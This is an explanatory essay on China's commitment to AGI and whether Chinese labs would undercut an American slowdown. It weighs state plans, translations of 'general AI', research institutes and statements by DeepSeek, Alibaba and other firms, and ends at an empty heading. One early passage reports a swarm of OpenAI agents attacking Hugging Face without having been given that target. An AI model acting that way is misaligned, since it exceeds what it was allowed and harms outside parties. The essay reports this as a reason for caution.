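# China's commitment to AGI and the prospects for coordination among frontier AI labs

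## What commitment to AGI means, and why it matters for slowing down

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Most frontier labs, the companies that train the world's most capable models or models close to them, are American, and Chinese firms follow closely. In 2026 the heads of some American labs began to argue that AI capabilities were growing faster than anyone could make them safe, and that developers should slow down together. The usual objection is that China is also racing to AGI and would take the lead.

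On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, set out principles for a law to limit the pace of the most advanced AI. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in a post for OpenAI, proposed limits on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Within days senior Chinese AI figures at a forum in Hong Kong rejected a slowdown. Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said "Development is paramount," according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026), which relays reporting by the South China Morning Post.

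*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) argued for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of AI capabilities without stopping it. Amodei gave two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors with little or no human involvement. He thought this had begun across the industry and had sharply sped up its progress since the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, though nobody had given them that target. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability would give researchers time to greatly reduce the danger.

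Amodei still wants to stay ahead of China, though. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. His company, Anthropic, had made the same argument in May in *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China. In September he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China did not slow down as well. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that a moratorium would cost America its edge. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported both remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, drawing on Reuters. Both men think competition with China limits how much AI development can slow down, but they disagree about how much.

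### The objection as a chain

In full, the objection runs:

1. China wants AGI.
2. China can reach it.
3. China would continue if American labs slowed.
4. So slowing forfeits the American lead.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. China might want AGI but lack the chips to build it. Chinese firms might also keep going at full speed because better models sell, even if nobody in Beijing cares about AGI. In that case the claim about what China wants would be false, but America could still lose its lead by slowing down.

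Whether slowing down would let Chinese labs catch up depends on the size of the American lead and on how much and for how long American labs slow, which the objection usually leaves out. The lead is the number of months Chinese models take to match the best American ones. Suppose both sides have been advancing at the same speed, and American labs then drop to a fraction *r* of their former pace for *T* months while Chinese labs keep theirs. The lead shrinks by (1 − *r*) × *T* months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) puts the lead at roughly two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. If American labs moved at half speed, a three-month lead would disappear in six months and a twelve-month lead in two years.

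That formula treats Chinese progress as independent of American progress, but Chinese labs may be learning from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* recounts Anthropic's accusation in February that three Chinese firms had done this to its Claude models on a large scale. To the extent that Chinese labs learn from American ones, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the American lead would shrink by less than the formula gives.

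How much the lead matters is also disputed. Anthropic argues that a government could field new military capabilities within weeks of a model acquiring them. Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread, doubts this in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026). His research on more than ten general-purpose technologies found that they took far longer to spread through economies and militaries. A commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Chinese labs could probably follow an American superintelligence closely, so America would not keep a monopoly unless its advantage were decisive at once, just as it did not keep one over nuclear weapons. If either is right, a few months matter less than the objection requires, though neither shows that they matter little. Ding's evidence comes from technologies such as electricity, which could not help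 design their own successors, whereas a small lead in AI might grow through recursive self-improvement.

### Four meanings of "committed to AGI"

People freely assert that China wants AGI, but the claim is ambiguous. In early 2025 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published an imaginary debate about it between a Believer and a Skeptic. They often talk past each other, because the Believer offers evidence of ambition and the Skeptic replies with evidence about priorities. It helps to separate four things.

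**Believing that AGI is near.** ChinaTalk uses the slang term "AGI-pilled" for people who expect AI to surpass humans across essentially all relevant kinds of thinking within years rather than decades, and who think this justifies large-scale investment. We can judge whether decision-makers believe this by what they forecast, preferably with dates, and whether they act on those forecasts. Warnings about AGI are weaker evidence than they seem, because people can worry about something they expect to be forty years away. The Believer argues that Chinese thinkers who fear extinction from AGI must believe in AGI, but their fear implies only that they think it is possible.

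**Naming AGI as a goal.** There is plenty of evidence for this in official plans, leaders' speeches and company statements, but a founder who wants to attract researchers has reason to announce a grand goal whatever he privately expects. Definitions also vary. When Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI the company's ultimate goal, he meant AI able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities, which is a lower bar than ChinaTalk's. State documents can be ambiguous because the Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or the much less ambitious "general-purpose AI".

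**Spending on AGI ahead of other uses** would show in the share of money, chips and staff that goes to training ever more capable general models, and in how concentrated those resources are. Total spending is weak evidence of it. The Believer treats the Bank of China's January 2025 announcement of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years for AI as proof of commitment, but the programme also covered robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and low-altitude aviation. A 2026 report by JPMorganChase describes China as betting on adoption and on building AI into physical systems, and the United States as betting on the most advanced models. A country can spend enormous sums on adoption and physical systems without caring much about AGI.

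Compute, the chips and data-centre capacity that train and run models, is harder to interpret as evidence of commitment. ChinaTalk's Believer blames the lack of giant Chinese clusters on American export controls. The Skeptic answers that China added an estimated million or more AI chips in 2024 but spread them across many small sites, which suggests a lack of conviction. Both could be right, and counting clusters alone cannot show whether the government does not want AGI or cannot buy the hardware.

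**Being willing to sacrifice other goals to reach AGI sooner** is what "racing" ought to mean. Only choices reveal this willingness, in cases where speed conflicted with something else the government or a company valued, such as social stability, safety or profit. The Skeptic's best example is Baidu, which demonstrated its chatbot ERNIE in March 2023 and then waited months for the Cyberspace Administration to finish its rules and grant a licence. This is real evidence that Beijing will accept delay for the sake of control, but the delay was to public release, and a lab can keep training its next model while it waits for permission to launch the last one. Speeches are weaker evidence. The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'* reported that Premier Li Qiang warned in June 2026 of the risk of "losing control of technology", but a warning alone doesn't show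 that anyone will give something up to reduce that risk.

Anthropic shows why the four need to be considered separately. It expects transformative AI soon, says so and spends accordingly, yet it has delayed its next model. Amodei wants to slow down because he believes such systems are close. Someone could also oppose slowing down while thinking AGI is a fantasy. For example, NDTV Profit, citing Nikkei Asia, describes a DeepSeek engineer who rejects pacing because he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, an objection that does not depend on believing in AGI.

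In early 2025, ChinaTalk judged that the Skeptic had won its debate on the question "Is China racing?", especially on government policy, where it found no clear sign that senior officials expected AGI soon. It warned that this verdict might not last. It also objected that the question treats China as a single actor, although its founders, officials and investors want different things.

### The Chinese actors

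- **Central and local government.** The Communist Party's Politburo and the State Council set priorities, ministries fund projects, and the Cyberspace Administration licenses AI services for public use. Provinces and cities run programmes of their own: Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong had all announced AGI initiatives by early 2025.
- **State-backed institutes.** These include Gao Wen's Peng Cheng Laboratory and two institutes in the capital, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Gao also sits on a national advisory committee on AI, so his opinions are some guide to official thinking, though they are not policy.
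- **Large technology firms.** Alibaba, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Tencent (the owner of WeChat) have big existing businesses that can pay for AI research and also compete with it for money. Alibaba and Tencent have invested in smaller AI companies too.
- **Specialist AI firms.** DeepSeek, which began with funding from its parent company High-Flyer, is the best known. The others are Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, and MiniMax.

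DeepSeek and its peers built their following on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This matters for slowing down because nobody can recall such a model after release. If a Chinese lab later adopts restraints, people can still run the copies they have already downloaded.

### Four levels of coordination

Coordination means that developers limit their own pace or practices on the understanding that others do the same. It can happen at four levels, and the strength of the objection about China depends on the level.

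The lowest level of coordination is restraint by a single lab, which counts as coordination only in that the lab hopes others will follow. Anthropic's delay is an example. It lasts at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and smaller research runs continue in the meantime. Even if those runs stopped, Anthropic would lose about a month and a half of progress. Its American rivals are best placed to benefit, so China is not the main worry here. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported that more than 1,200 employees of AI companies made a similar point in a petition last summer, which said "intense competitive pressure" kept any single lab from slowing alone.

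An understanding among American labs would deal with that problem. In a post of 30 November, OpenAI complained of having to make safety decisions without knowing whether other labs keep to comparable standards, and asked for shared ones. Rivals who agree to hold back a product may be breaking competition law, and Amodei conceded in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. The White House gave some that same month through an accord with the large technology companies, which thezvi, in *AI #188*, read as allowing the labs to meet and agree on safety standards.

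A national law would also bind labs that don't want to slow down. Amodei's proposal includes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days during which a lab could not use a much more capable new model to build its successors, except for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The objection applies fully to such a law, and to any understanding that includes all the American labs, because everyone in the United States would slow down while nobody in China has promised anything. Amodei would slow China through tighter controls on chip exports and limits on Chinese firms' remote access to data centres. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions anyway. That is hard to reconcile with a gap of two or three months, unless Chinese labs depend on American ones more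 than the gap suggests.

Only an agreement between the United States and China would remove the objection to slowing down, rather than work around it. The difficulty is verification, since each country would need ways to check that the other is keeping its word. Amodei's September plan puts such coordination last, and only "to the extent this is possible".

Some of the four meanings of commitment matter much more than others for an agreement to slow down. A government can name AGI as a national goal, and even spend heavily on it, and still accept a limit that also binds its rival. But if it would sacrifice almost anything to build AGI first, it has a strong motive to sign and then cheat.

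## What China's state plans and leaders say about general AI

China's leaders have used the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) in at least three major documents: a national AI plan in 2017, a Politburo statement in 2023 and the Five-Year Plan of 2026. Each mention is only a few words long. The surrounding text and the targets that officials have to meet are better evidence of what Beijing wants than the phrase itself. People on both sides of the dispute over whether it means AGI or only general-purpose AI tend to overestimate how much the answer matters.

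### The documents

The earliest plan is the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (New Generation AI Development Plan, 2017). Its opening pages describe AI as a strategic technology and a new focus of international competition. MacroPolo's *ChinAI Archive* lists its targets: keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030, with a core industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan a year. None of these targets is AGI, and Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, found the term only once in the plan, in a line promoting research on 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论, or "data-driven general AI mathematical models and theories".

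The Politburo used the phrase in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It called for officials to 重视通用人工智能发展 (attach importance to the development of general AI), and in the same sentence to build an "innovation ecosystem" and guard against risks. Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, thought this was the first time a Politburo readout had promoted general AI, and considered it a clear change of policy. But the full paragraph, which Irene and Westgarth reproduce in *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, comes from a meeting about the economy. The sentence on general AI follows one about electric vehicles, charging stations and power grids.

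In April 2025, Xi Jinping chaired the Politburo's first study session on AI since 2018. According to Xinhua (2025), he called for self-reliance and for AI that is "strongly oriented toward applications". In a discussion of the session in DigiChina's *Forum*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted that the readout did not mention AGI, superintelligence, or even large language models. The expert who addressed the Politburo, Zheng Nanning, works on computer vision and pattern recognition, which are not the areas of AI now booming. Toner acknowledged that the readout might show only what the Party wanted outsiders to hear.

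In August 2025, the State Council issued *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), its opinions on the "AI Plus" initiative, which set much more concrete targets. New smart devices, AI agents and similar applications should reach a penetration rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. By 2035, China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". The first action listed is on science, where the State Council wants AI to speed up major discoveries "from 0 to 1". Chan finds no direct reference to AGI in the initiative.

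The phrase appears again in the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. In one sentence, the plan encourages innovation in multimodal AI (which handles text, images and sound together), AI agents, embodied AI (which learns by acting through a real or simulated body) and swarm intelligence (many systems working together), then adds 探索通用人工智能发展路径. The state news agency Xinhua translated this as "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence" in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), a report on the draft of 5 March. The official text published on 13 March contains the same words. A forum post, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, reproduces the Chinese and remarks that the drafters gave less than half a sentence of a 140-page document to what the post considers the most important invention in history.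 It infers that they probably don't understand what AGI means.

Xi's keynote at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai was mainly about international cooperation. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes him presenting a new international AI organisation as a milestone. The organisation has 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. Xi also emphasised open source and AI as a public good, as he had before.

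### What the phrase means

Heide notes that translators render 通用人工智能 in three ways, depending on context: "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" and "general-purpose artificial intelligence".

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, who study Chinese science at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), think the first is right and the dispute is a distraction. In an interview with Mercy Kuo for The Diplomat, they traced the phrase to the researcher Pei Wang, who proposed it for the concept his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising in English as AGI. Their team had read thousands of Chinese AI documents and found the two terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in parentheses after the Chinese. The abstract of *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this. Xinhua's English version of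 the Five-Year Plan also supports Hannas and Chang, since its translators could have written "general-purpose AI" but didn't.

Chan thinks official texts usually mean something closer to "general-purpose AI". His main evidence is a 2023 People's Daily article that explained the Politburo's phrase by contrasting it with specialised AI (专用人工智能), which does only one task. The article supports him less than he suggests, because it also says that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and reasons like a person. But its example is a system that takes in text, images and speech and uses what it knows to solve a new task. The best chatbots of 2026 already do much of this. Economic Daily, another state newspaper, defined the term in 2023 by "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability", without mentioning human-level ability.

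Even in English, the term "AGI" is ambiguous. The South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* translated the phrase in the Politburo's statement as AGI, which it explained as "a more powerful version of current AI technologies". The Chinese philosopher Liu, in *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* ("The complex faces of AGI"), complains that technical writers don't define the term consistently or agree on how to measure it. So a scientist who suggests the phrase for a plan may mean human-level AI, while the provincial official who carries it out takes it to mean large models.

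The translation bears on whether Beijing has named AGI as a goal, but it gives almost no evidence of whether Chinese leaders think AGI is near or what they would give up to get it sooner. If Hannas and Chang are right about every document, the Five-Year Plan commits China to exploring routes to human-level AI, in a sentence with no date or measure of success. If Chan is right about every document, the phrase is no longer evidence of a state AGI goal, but the state still funds institutes whose directors say plainly that they want to build human-like minds.

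### What state-backed researchers are doing

To assess China's claims to be working towards AGI, CSET studied scientific papers that Chinese researchers published in Chinese and English between 2018 and 2022. Most were about routine applications, but CSET also found "a significant body" of work on what it called AGI precursor technologies, and concluded that the claims are genuine. The greatest concentration of this work was in the Beijing area.

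This result depends on what counts as a precursor. A related CSET study, which rejects the term AGI as ambiguous, identified three areas of Chinese research as potentially relevant to general AI: machine learning, brain-inspired AI and brain-computer interfaces. Researchers also work in all three for medical and commercial reasons. Papers in these areas are good evidence of what Chinese scientists can do and find interesting, but weaker evidence of what the state is trying to build.

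In *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked more narrowly at whether Chinese scientists doubt that language models can lead to general AI, and whether they are pursuing alternatives. They searched for papers from 2021 onwards, with mainly Chinese authors, that mentioned both general AI and large language models. They found 35 documents in CSET's collection and another 43 on the web. The lead analyst discarded 15 as off topic. A subject expert reviewed the remaining 63 and highlighted 24 that addressed weaknesses preventing language models from reaching general AI.

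The search covered only papers that mentioned both subjects, so it can show that such research exists but not how common it is. Some of the 24 also look like ordinary work on improving language models, which engineers fully committed to those models write too. One is a survey of in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, and another is about more efficient ways to fine-tune a model.

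The scientists' statements are better evidence. Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), compared progress in Chinese language models to climbing Mount Everest when the real goal is to reach the moon. Huang Tiejun, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, named three routes to general AI: models trained on huge amounts of data, embodied models and brain emulation. Tang Jie, who founded Zhipu, thought scaling up language models still had a long way to go but would not be enough without embodiment. All three spoke before the models of 2025 and 2026, which reason much better, and some may have changed their minds since.

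These views help explain the half-sentence in the Five-Year Plan. In May 2023 Beijing's city government issued measures on general AI that covered large models in four items and, in a separate one, called for "exploring new paths" (新路径), including embodied and brain-inspired AI. In March 2024 Wu Zhaohui, a vice president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and former vice minister of science, called on China to explore the development of general AI along multiple paths (多路径地探索通用人工智能发展). His list included embodied and group intelligence. The Five-Year Plan uses nearly the same wording, right after mentioning embodied and swarm intelligence. The drafters most likely wanted the state to back several approaches because nobody knows which will work. This shows a real interest in general AI, but it is very different from deciding to build the largest language model as fast as possible.

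The most ambitious test of the embodied approach is in Wuhan, which Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) examine in *Wuhan's AI Development*. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform" to bring AI into the city's industry and research. By September 2024 the city's AI computing centre reportedly served 300 companies. In November 2022 a new Peking University institute in the same zone set out to build a "large-scale social simulator". A BIGAI researcher described it as a virtual society of millions of people, where software agents interact in a realistic 3D environment and officials can test decisions before making them. Zhu added that it could monitor population flows in very large cities.

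The developers hope that AI which learns from a whole city's activity will become steadily more general. Hannas and colleagues take this hope seriously and think the project could matter far more than DeepSeek's early models did. But the developers describe using it for industrial services and social control, which a city government would want whether or not they led to AGI. The city's willingness to host the project is therefore weak evidence that it believes the project will lead to AGI.

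BIGAI is the clearest case of the Chinese state funding AGI under that name. A profile in the World Robot Conference's *迈向通用人工智能* (2026) says Zhu returned from the United States in September 2020 to found it. In 2023 the institute and Peking University created a national key laboratory for general AI. In 2024 it unveiled Tong Tong, a virtual little girl billed as the world's first general agent, and the Beijing government's annual work report mentioned her. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* reproduces remarks in which Zhu says Tong Tong began in a small room with toys on a desktop, then moved to an apartment with a family, and later to a virtual town where she has to work out whom to ask for help. He dismisses most companies' talk of AGI as fundraising, and objects to the common view that America pursues AGI while China pursues AI Plus.

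A state programme can therefore aim at AGI without racing to scale language models. This matters for the objection that China would overtake American labs if they slowed down. Those labs are mostly scaling large models, while projects like Tong Tong and the Wuhan simulator take a different approach, so an American slowdown would help them only by giving them more time. If their approach is right, America could lose its lead even without slowing down. If it fails, the money and talent put into it will not have gone into catching up. In either case, the objection has to rest mainly on Chinese companies that build large models.

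### Diffusion or the frontier?

The strongest statement of the view that Beijing isn't racing is *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025 and written by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher. They argued that most of China's influential policy advisers regard current methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably an inadequate one. They said that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. According to them, the leaders wanted growth through AI adoption, so that the economy could move away from low-cost exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke think the race to AGI is between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI to lobby against regulation.

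RAND's *Full Stack* (June 2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy, found that Beijing discusses AI less abstractly than Washington does and focuses on its economic and industrial uses. By 2030 Beijing wants AI to be a $100 billion industry that adds more than $1 trillion of value to other industries. The government supports everything from chips to robots, and RAND expects this to help Chinese firms compete with American ones.

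Chan suggests that if Beijing were racing to build AGI, it would have rushed to allow imports of as many of Nvidia's H200 chips as possible, would be taking over data centres from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent to centralise computing power, and would be pushing developers to keep their best models closed. In February 2026 he saw none of these signs. The chip limits are the most telling, because Beijing gave up computing power that its labs could have used immediately in order to protect its own chip industry. That would be hard to justify if it expected AGI within two or three years, but might seem sensible if it expected a contest lasting decades.

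The third of Chan's signs has since become less clear. The Asia Society reported from the World AI Conference that Chinese lab leaders had felt no government pressure to close their models. It also mentioned public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions on advanced domestic models. Such restrictions would be the kind of change Chan said should make people take notice.

Others think this line of argument mistakes a focus on deployment for indifference to the frontier. The fullest case is the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, which argues that Beijing treats frontier breakthroughs and broad deployment as two halves of one strategy, in which deployment brings commercial value and political legitimacy, and breakthroughs free China from dependence on foreign technology. A later article in The Wire China similarly criticizes analysts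 who call China "not AGI-pilled", arguing that they were surprised when Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2 turned out to be state of the art. In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute judged that policymakers were "tacitly supportive" of AGI, provided it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

Loke's own account of Chinese policy partly supports this second view. She wrote in the same forum that Xi's approach combines strong state support with an acceptance that the market, not the government, delivers breakthroughs. If so, Beijing has little need to order anyone to build AGI, because companies are already trying. It has more reason to push adoption, since hospitals and factories don't adopt AI just because a lab has built it. Official documents would then contain many adoption targets and almost nothing about AGI, even if the leadership welcomed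 both.

The Jamestown Foundation overreaches, however, when it calls AGI a "top-priority project". It says that the AI Plus opinions made "applied AGI" a national benchmark, but the targets it refers to are for smart devices and AI agents. It also cites as evidence a June 2025 meeting at which industrial officials discussed 通用大模型, or general large models. The officials were distinguishing these from models built for particular industries, so "general-purpose" is clearly the right translation. The foundation concedes that Xi didn't use the term AGI in 2018, but argues that his speech presupposed the ambition. By that standard, almost any government that pays for advanced AI research is pursuing AGI. The Wire China's later article cites Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2, but companies made those models, so they show that Chinese labs care about the frontier without showing that the Politburo does.

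Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke seem to be right about Beijing's priorities. The Five-Year Plan, which came out after their article, mentions general AI but doesn't make it a target, so it weakens their argument only a little. But their critics are right that Beijing can put adoption first and still want the best models in the world.

### What a plan can show

The preamble to the Five-Year Plan, as printed in Hubei Daily's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要* (2026), says the plan sets out the state's strategic intentions, defines the government's priorities and guides the behaviour of everyone else. Plans are therefore good evidence of what officials will try to deliver, especially when they include numerical targets. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on technology in the new plan describes how local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without regard to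 demand or whether the grid could power them. The new plan tries to bring this construction under central control.

Local officials' targets focus on adoption and industry. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) calls for a core "intelligent economy" industry worth more than 250 billion yuan by 2030. It also adopts the State Council's AI Plus target of a penetration rate above 90% for new AI devices and agents. These targets give Chongqing officials a strong reason to get AI into factories and offices, whereas they would find it much harder to get credit for exploring paths to AGI.

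Local officials also have reason to borrow whatever phrase the Politburo has just used. In December 2023, eight months after the Politburo's statement, Inner Mongolia and Anhui held competitions in "general artificial intelligence" *applications*. More than 120 companies entered Inner Mongolia's competition, and more than 300 project teams entered Anhui's, where winners could receive provincial subsidies. Such events show how fast a phrase can spread through the Chinese system, but they aren't evidence that anyone involved expected human-level AI.

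Plans are even weaker evidence about when Chinese leaders expect AGI. If the officials who drafted the Five-Year Plan had thought AGI likely by 2030, they would probably have written much more about it, since it would upset almost everything else they were planning. Their brevity suggests they didn't expect it, but only weakly, because officials might avoid such an unsettling subject in a public document, and the leadership could change its mind long before the next plan. A published plan also wouldn't mention a secret programme. According to Geopolitechs, some foreigners wonder whether China is hiding one, largely because its officials say so little about AGI. Such a programme would need enormous numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and many of the country's best researchers, all of which are harder to hide than the leadership's intentions.

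## What Chinese AI companies say they are building

Leading figures at six Chinese AI companies have said they want to build AGI or are working towards it, and some also talk about superintelligence. They seldom say when they expect AGI, they don't all mean the same thing by the term, and several admit they are behind the Americans. The objection about China rests mainly on companies like these.

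### DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has been the most consistent about pursuing AGI. ChinaTalk quoted him in its early-2025 debate as saying "Our destination is AGI." He treated business as secondary. In a July 2024 interview translated by MR Online, he said DeepSeek had accidentally set off a price war among Chinese model makers. According to GZERO Media's *DeepSeek says no to outside investment for now*, he also turned away outside investors, reportedly because their money might end free, open models.

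In 2026 Liang changed his mind about investors, and his pitch at a four-hour meeting with them is the fullest account of what he thinks he is building. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng Breaks His Silence* dates the meeting to 20 May. A supposed transcript spread online in July. Liang has not confirmed it, and Bloomberg had not verified it when it reported, in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026), that he had suspended a second fundraising round. Bloomberg's sources said he did so partly out of frustration at online reports of what he had told investors. This suggests that the transcript is roughly accurate, although an inaccurate one might have annoyed him just as much.

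However, there is evidence of his commitment to AGI apart from the transcript. Fan and Li reported that in at least one meeting he promised investors that he would pursue AGI and keep releasing open models. A month before the leak, Jiang and Chen had already reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures Liang Wenfeng’s grip* that he repeatedly told investors he would pursue AGI.

According to the selected questions and answers in Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, Liang thinks the main thing today's AI lacks is continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training ends. He said that nobody had found a method that works. He wants to solve this first because it would speed up DeepSeek's own research. He said each new model is meant first to help DeepSeek build the next one faster, and only then to be useful to other people.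 He thinks AGI will have "no critical point" at which it suddenly arrives, but that progress could speed up as AI contributes more to AI research.

This is an early form of recursive self-improvement, although Liang said the AI still works only alongside people. Liang described this process as the fastest route to AGI, whereas Amodei gave it as a reason to slow down. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours.

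Still, Liang doesn't seem willing to sacrifice everything to reach AGI first. According to ChinaTalk's analysis of the minutes, DeepSeek's researchers rarely work overtime and spend about half their time on projects they choose themselves. Liang expects America to stay ahead in capability for now. He told investors that if technical progress stopped, DeepSeek would put everything into selling access to its models, and that this would be enough to support a listed company.

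Liang was blunt about his independence from the state, saying "the government won't give me a single cent". Fan and Li list the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund among the backers of the funding round that closed in June. Liang may have been right, since an investment isn't a grant, but the state now has a stake in a company whose founder says it exists to build AGI.

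### Alibaba

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, first gave a commercial reason for wanting AGI. In early 2025 he argued that wages make up half of global GDP, so AI that could do most of what people do would create the world's largest industry. On 24 September 2025, at Alibaba's cloud conference in Hangzhou, he went much further. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*, he defined AGI as "an intelligent system with human-like general cognitive abilities" and said that it now appeared inevitable. Its purpose would be to free people from 80% of routine work. After AGI would come superintelligence, which would surpass people and improve itself. He described three stages on the way:

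1. **Emergence of intelligence.** Models learn from humans, using the text that people have put on the internet, until they can converse, reason and approach the best human performance in many subjects.
2. **Autonomous action.** Models assist humans by using tools, writing code and carrying out complicated tasks towards goals that people set. Wu said the world was in this stage already.
3. **Self-iteration.** Models surpass humans. For this they need raw data from the physical world, where today they mostly get people's summaries of it, and they need to learn by themselves, which includes building their own training infrastructure and upgrading their own architectures.

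Wu gave no date for the third stage, and he used the terms loosely. At a conference in Wuzhen that November, he named the stages as intelligent emergence, AGI and superintelligence, according to Zhang (2025) on the Chinese business site TMTPost. If these match the stages in his earlier speech, then AGI is the age of tool-using agents, which he said had already begun and which requires much less than human-like cognition.

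Wu was also promoting Alibaba's cloud business. He predicted that only five or six "super AI cloud" platforms would survive worldwide, and presented Alibaba's as one of them. ChinaTalk's introduction to the writer Afra's guest column on the speech notes that Alibaba's shares jumped on its cloud growth and spending plans. It suggests that, although Wu seemed sincere, this is probably the best explanation for Alibaba's new rhetoric.

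### Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax

The founders of the specialist firms had all named AGI as their goal by the time of ChinaTalk's debate. Tang Jie of Z.ai spoke of research on superintelligence and "superalignment" (keeping AI under control once it is more capable than people) and said his company aimed to lead the world. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's gruelling retreat of the 1930s, so he presumably didn't expect to reach AGI soon.

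At AGI-Next, a summit in Beijing in January 2026, Tang said that AGI needs sustained effort over many years and offers no quick wins. He thought that computers' advantages in storage, programming and search might together amount to superintelligence in some areas. Yang told the summit that he had asked his company's model, Kimi, about the dangers. He quoted its answer that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, has talked more about obstacles. In Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, he recalled that many people once thought better algorithms would lead directly to AGI, and later worried that the internet didn't hold enough usable data.

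### Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu

Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist. At a company event in Beijing in 2026, he said he wanted China to have a long-term organisation devoted to AGI that would combine basic research, product development and exploration of the frontier. NDTV, quoting CNBC, reports that he called this "my personal goal", so it is not yet a Tencent plan, although he said it beside the head of Tencent's cloud business and senior Beijing officials took part in the event. He also suggested that China's advantage might lie in smaller, cheaper models that handle everyday tasks reliably.

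ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a research vice president at Google DeepMind, in early 2025 to lead research at Seed, its AI division. It has also launched a phone with ZTE on which its Doubao assistant can operate apps by itself. A company might do both to pursue AGI or simply to build a better assistant.

Robin Li of Baidu was the best-known sceptic among the heads of large firms. He thought AGI was at least about a decade away, and ChinaTalk's Skeptic quoted him as saying that the most powerful AI was "far from AGI" and that nobody knew how to reach it. He made those remarks before the much more capable agents of 2026, so they are poor evidence of what he thinks now. They still show that a Chinese company can build large models and compete hard to sell them under a chief executive who doesn't expect AGI soon.

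### What they said at AGI-Next

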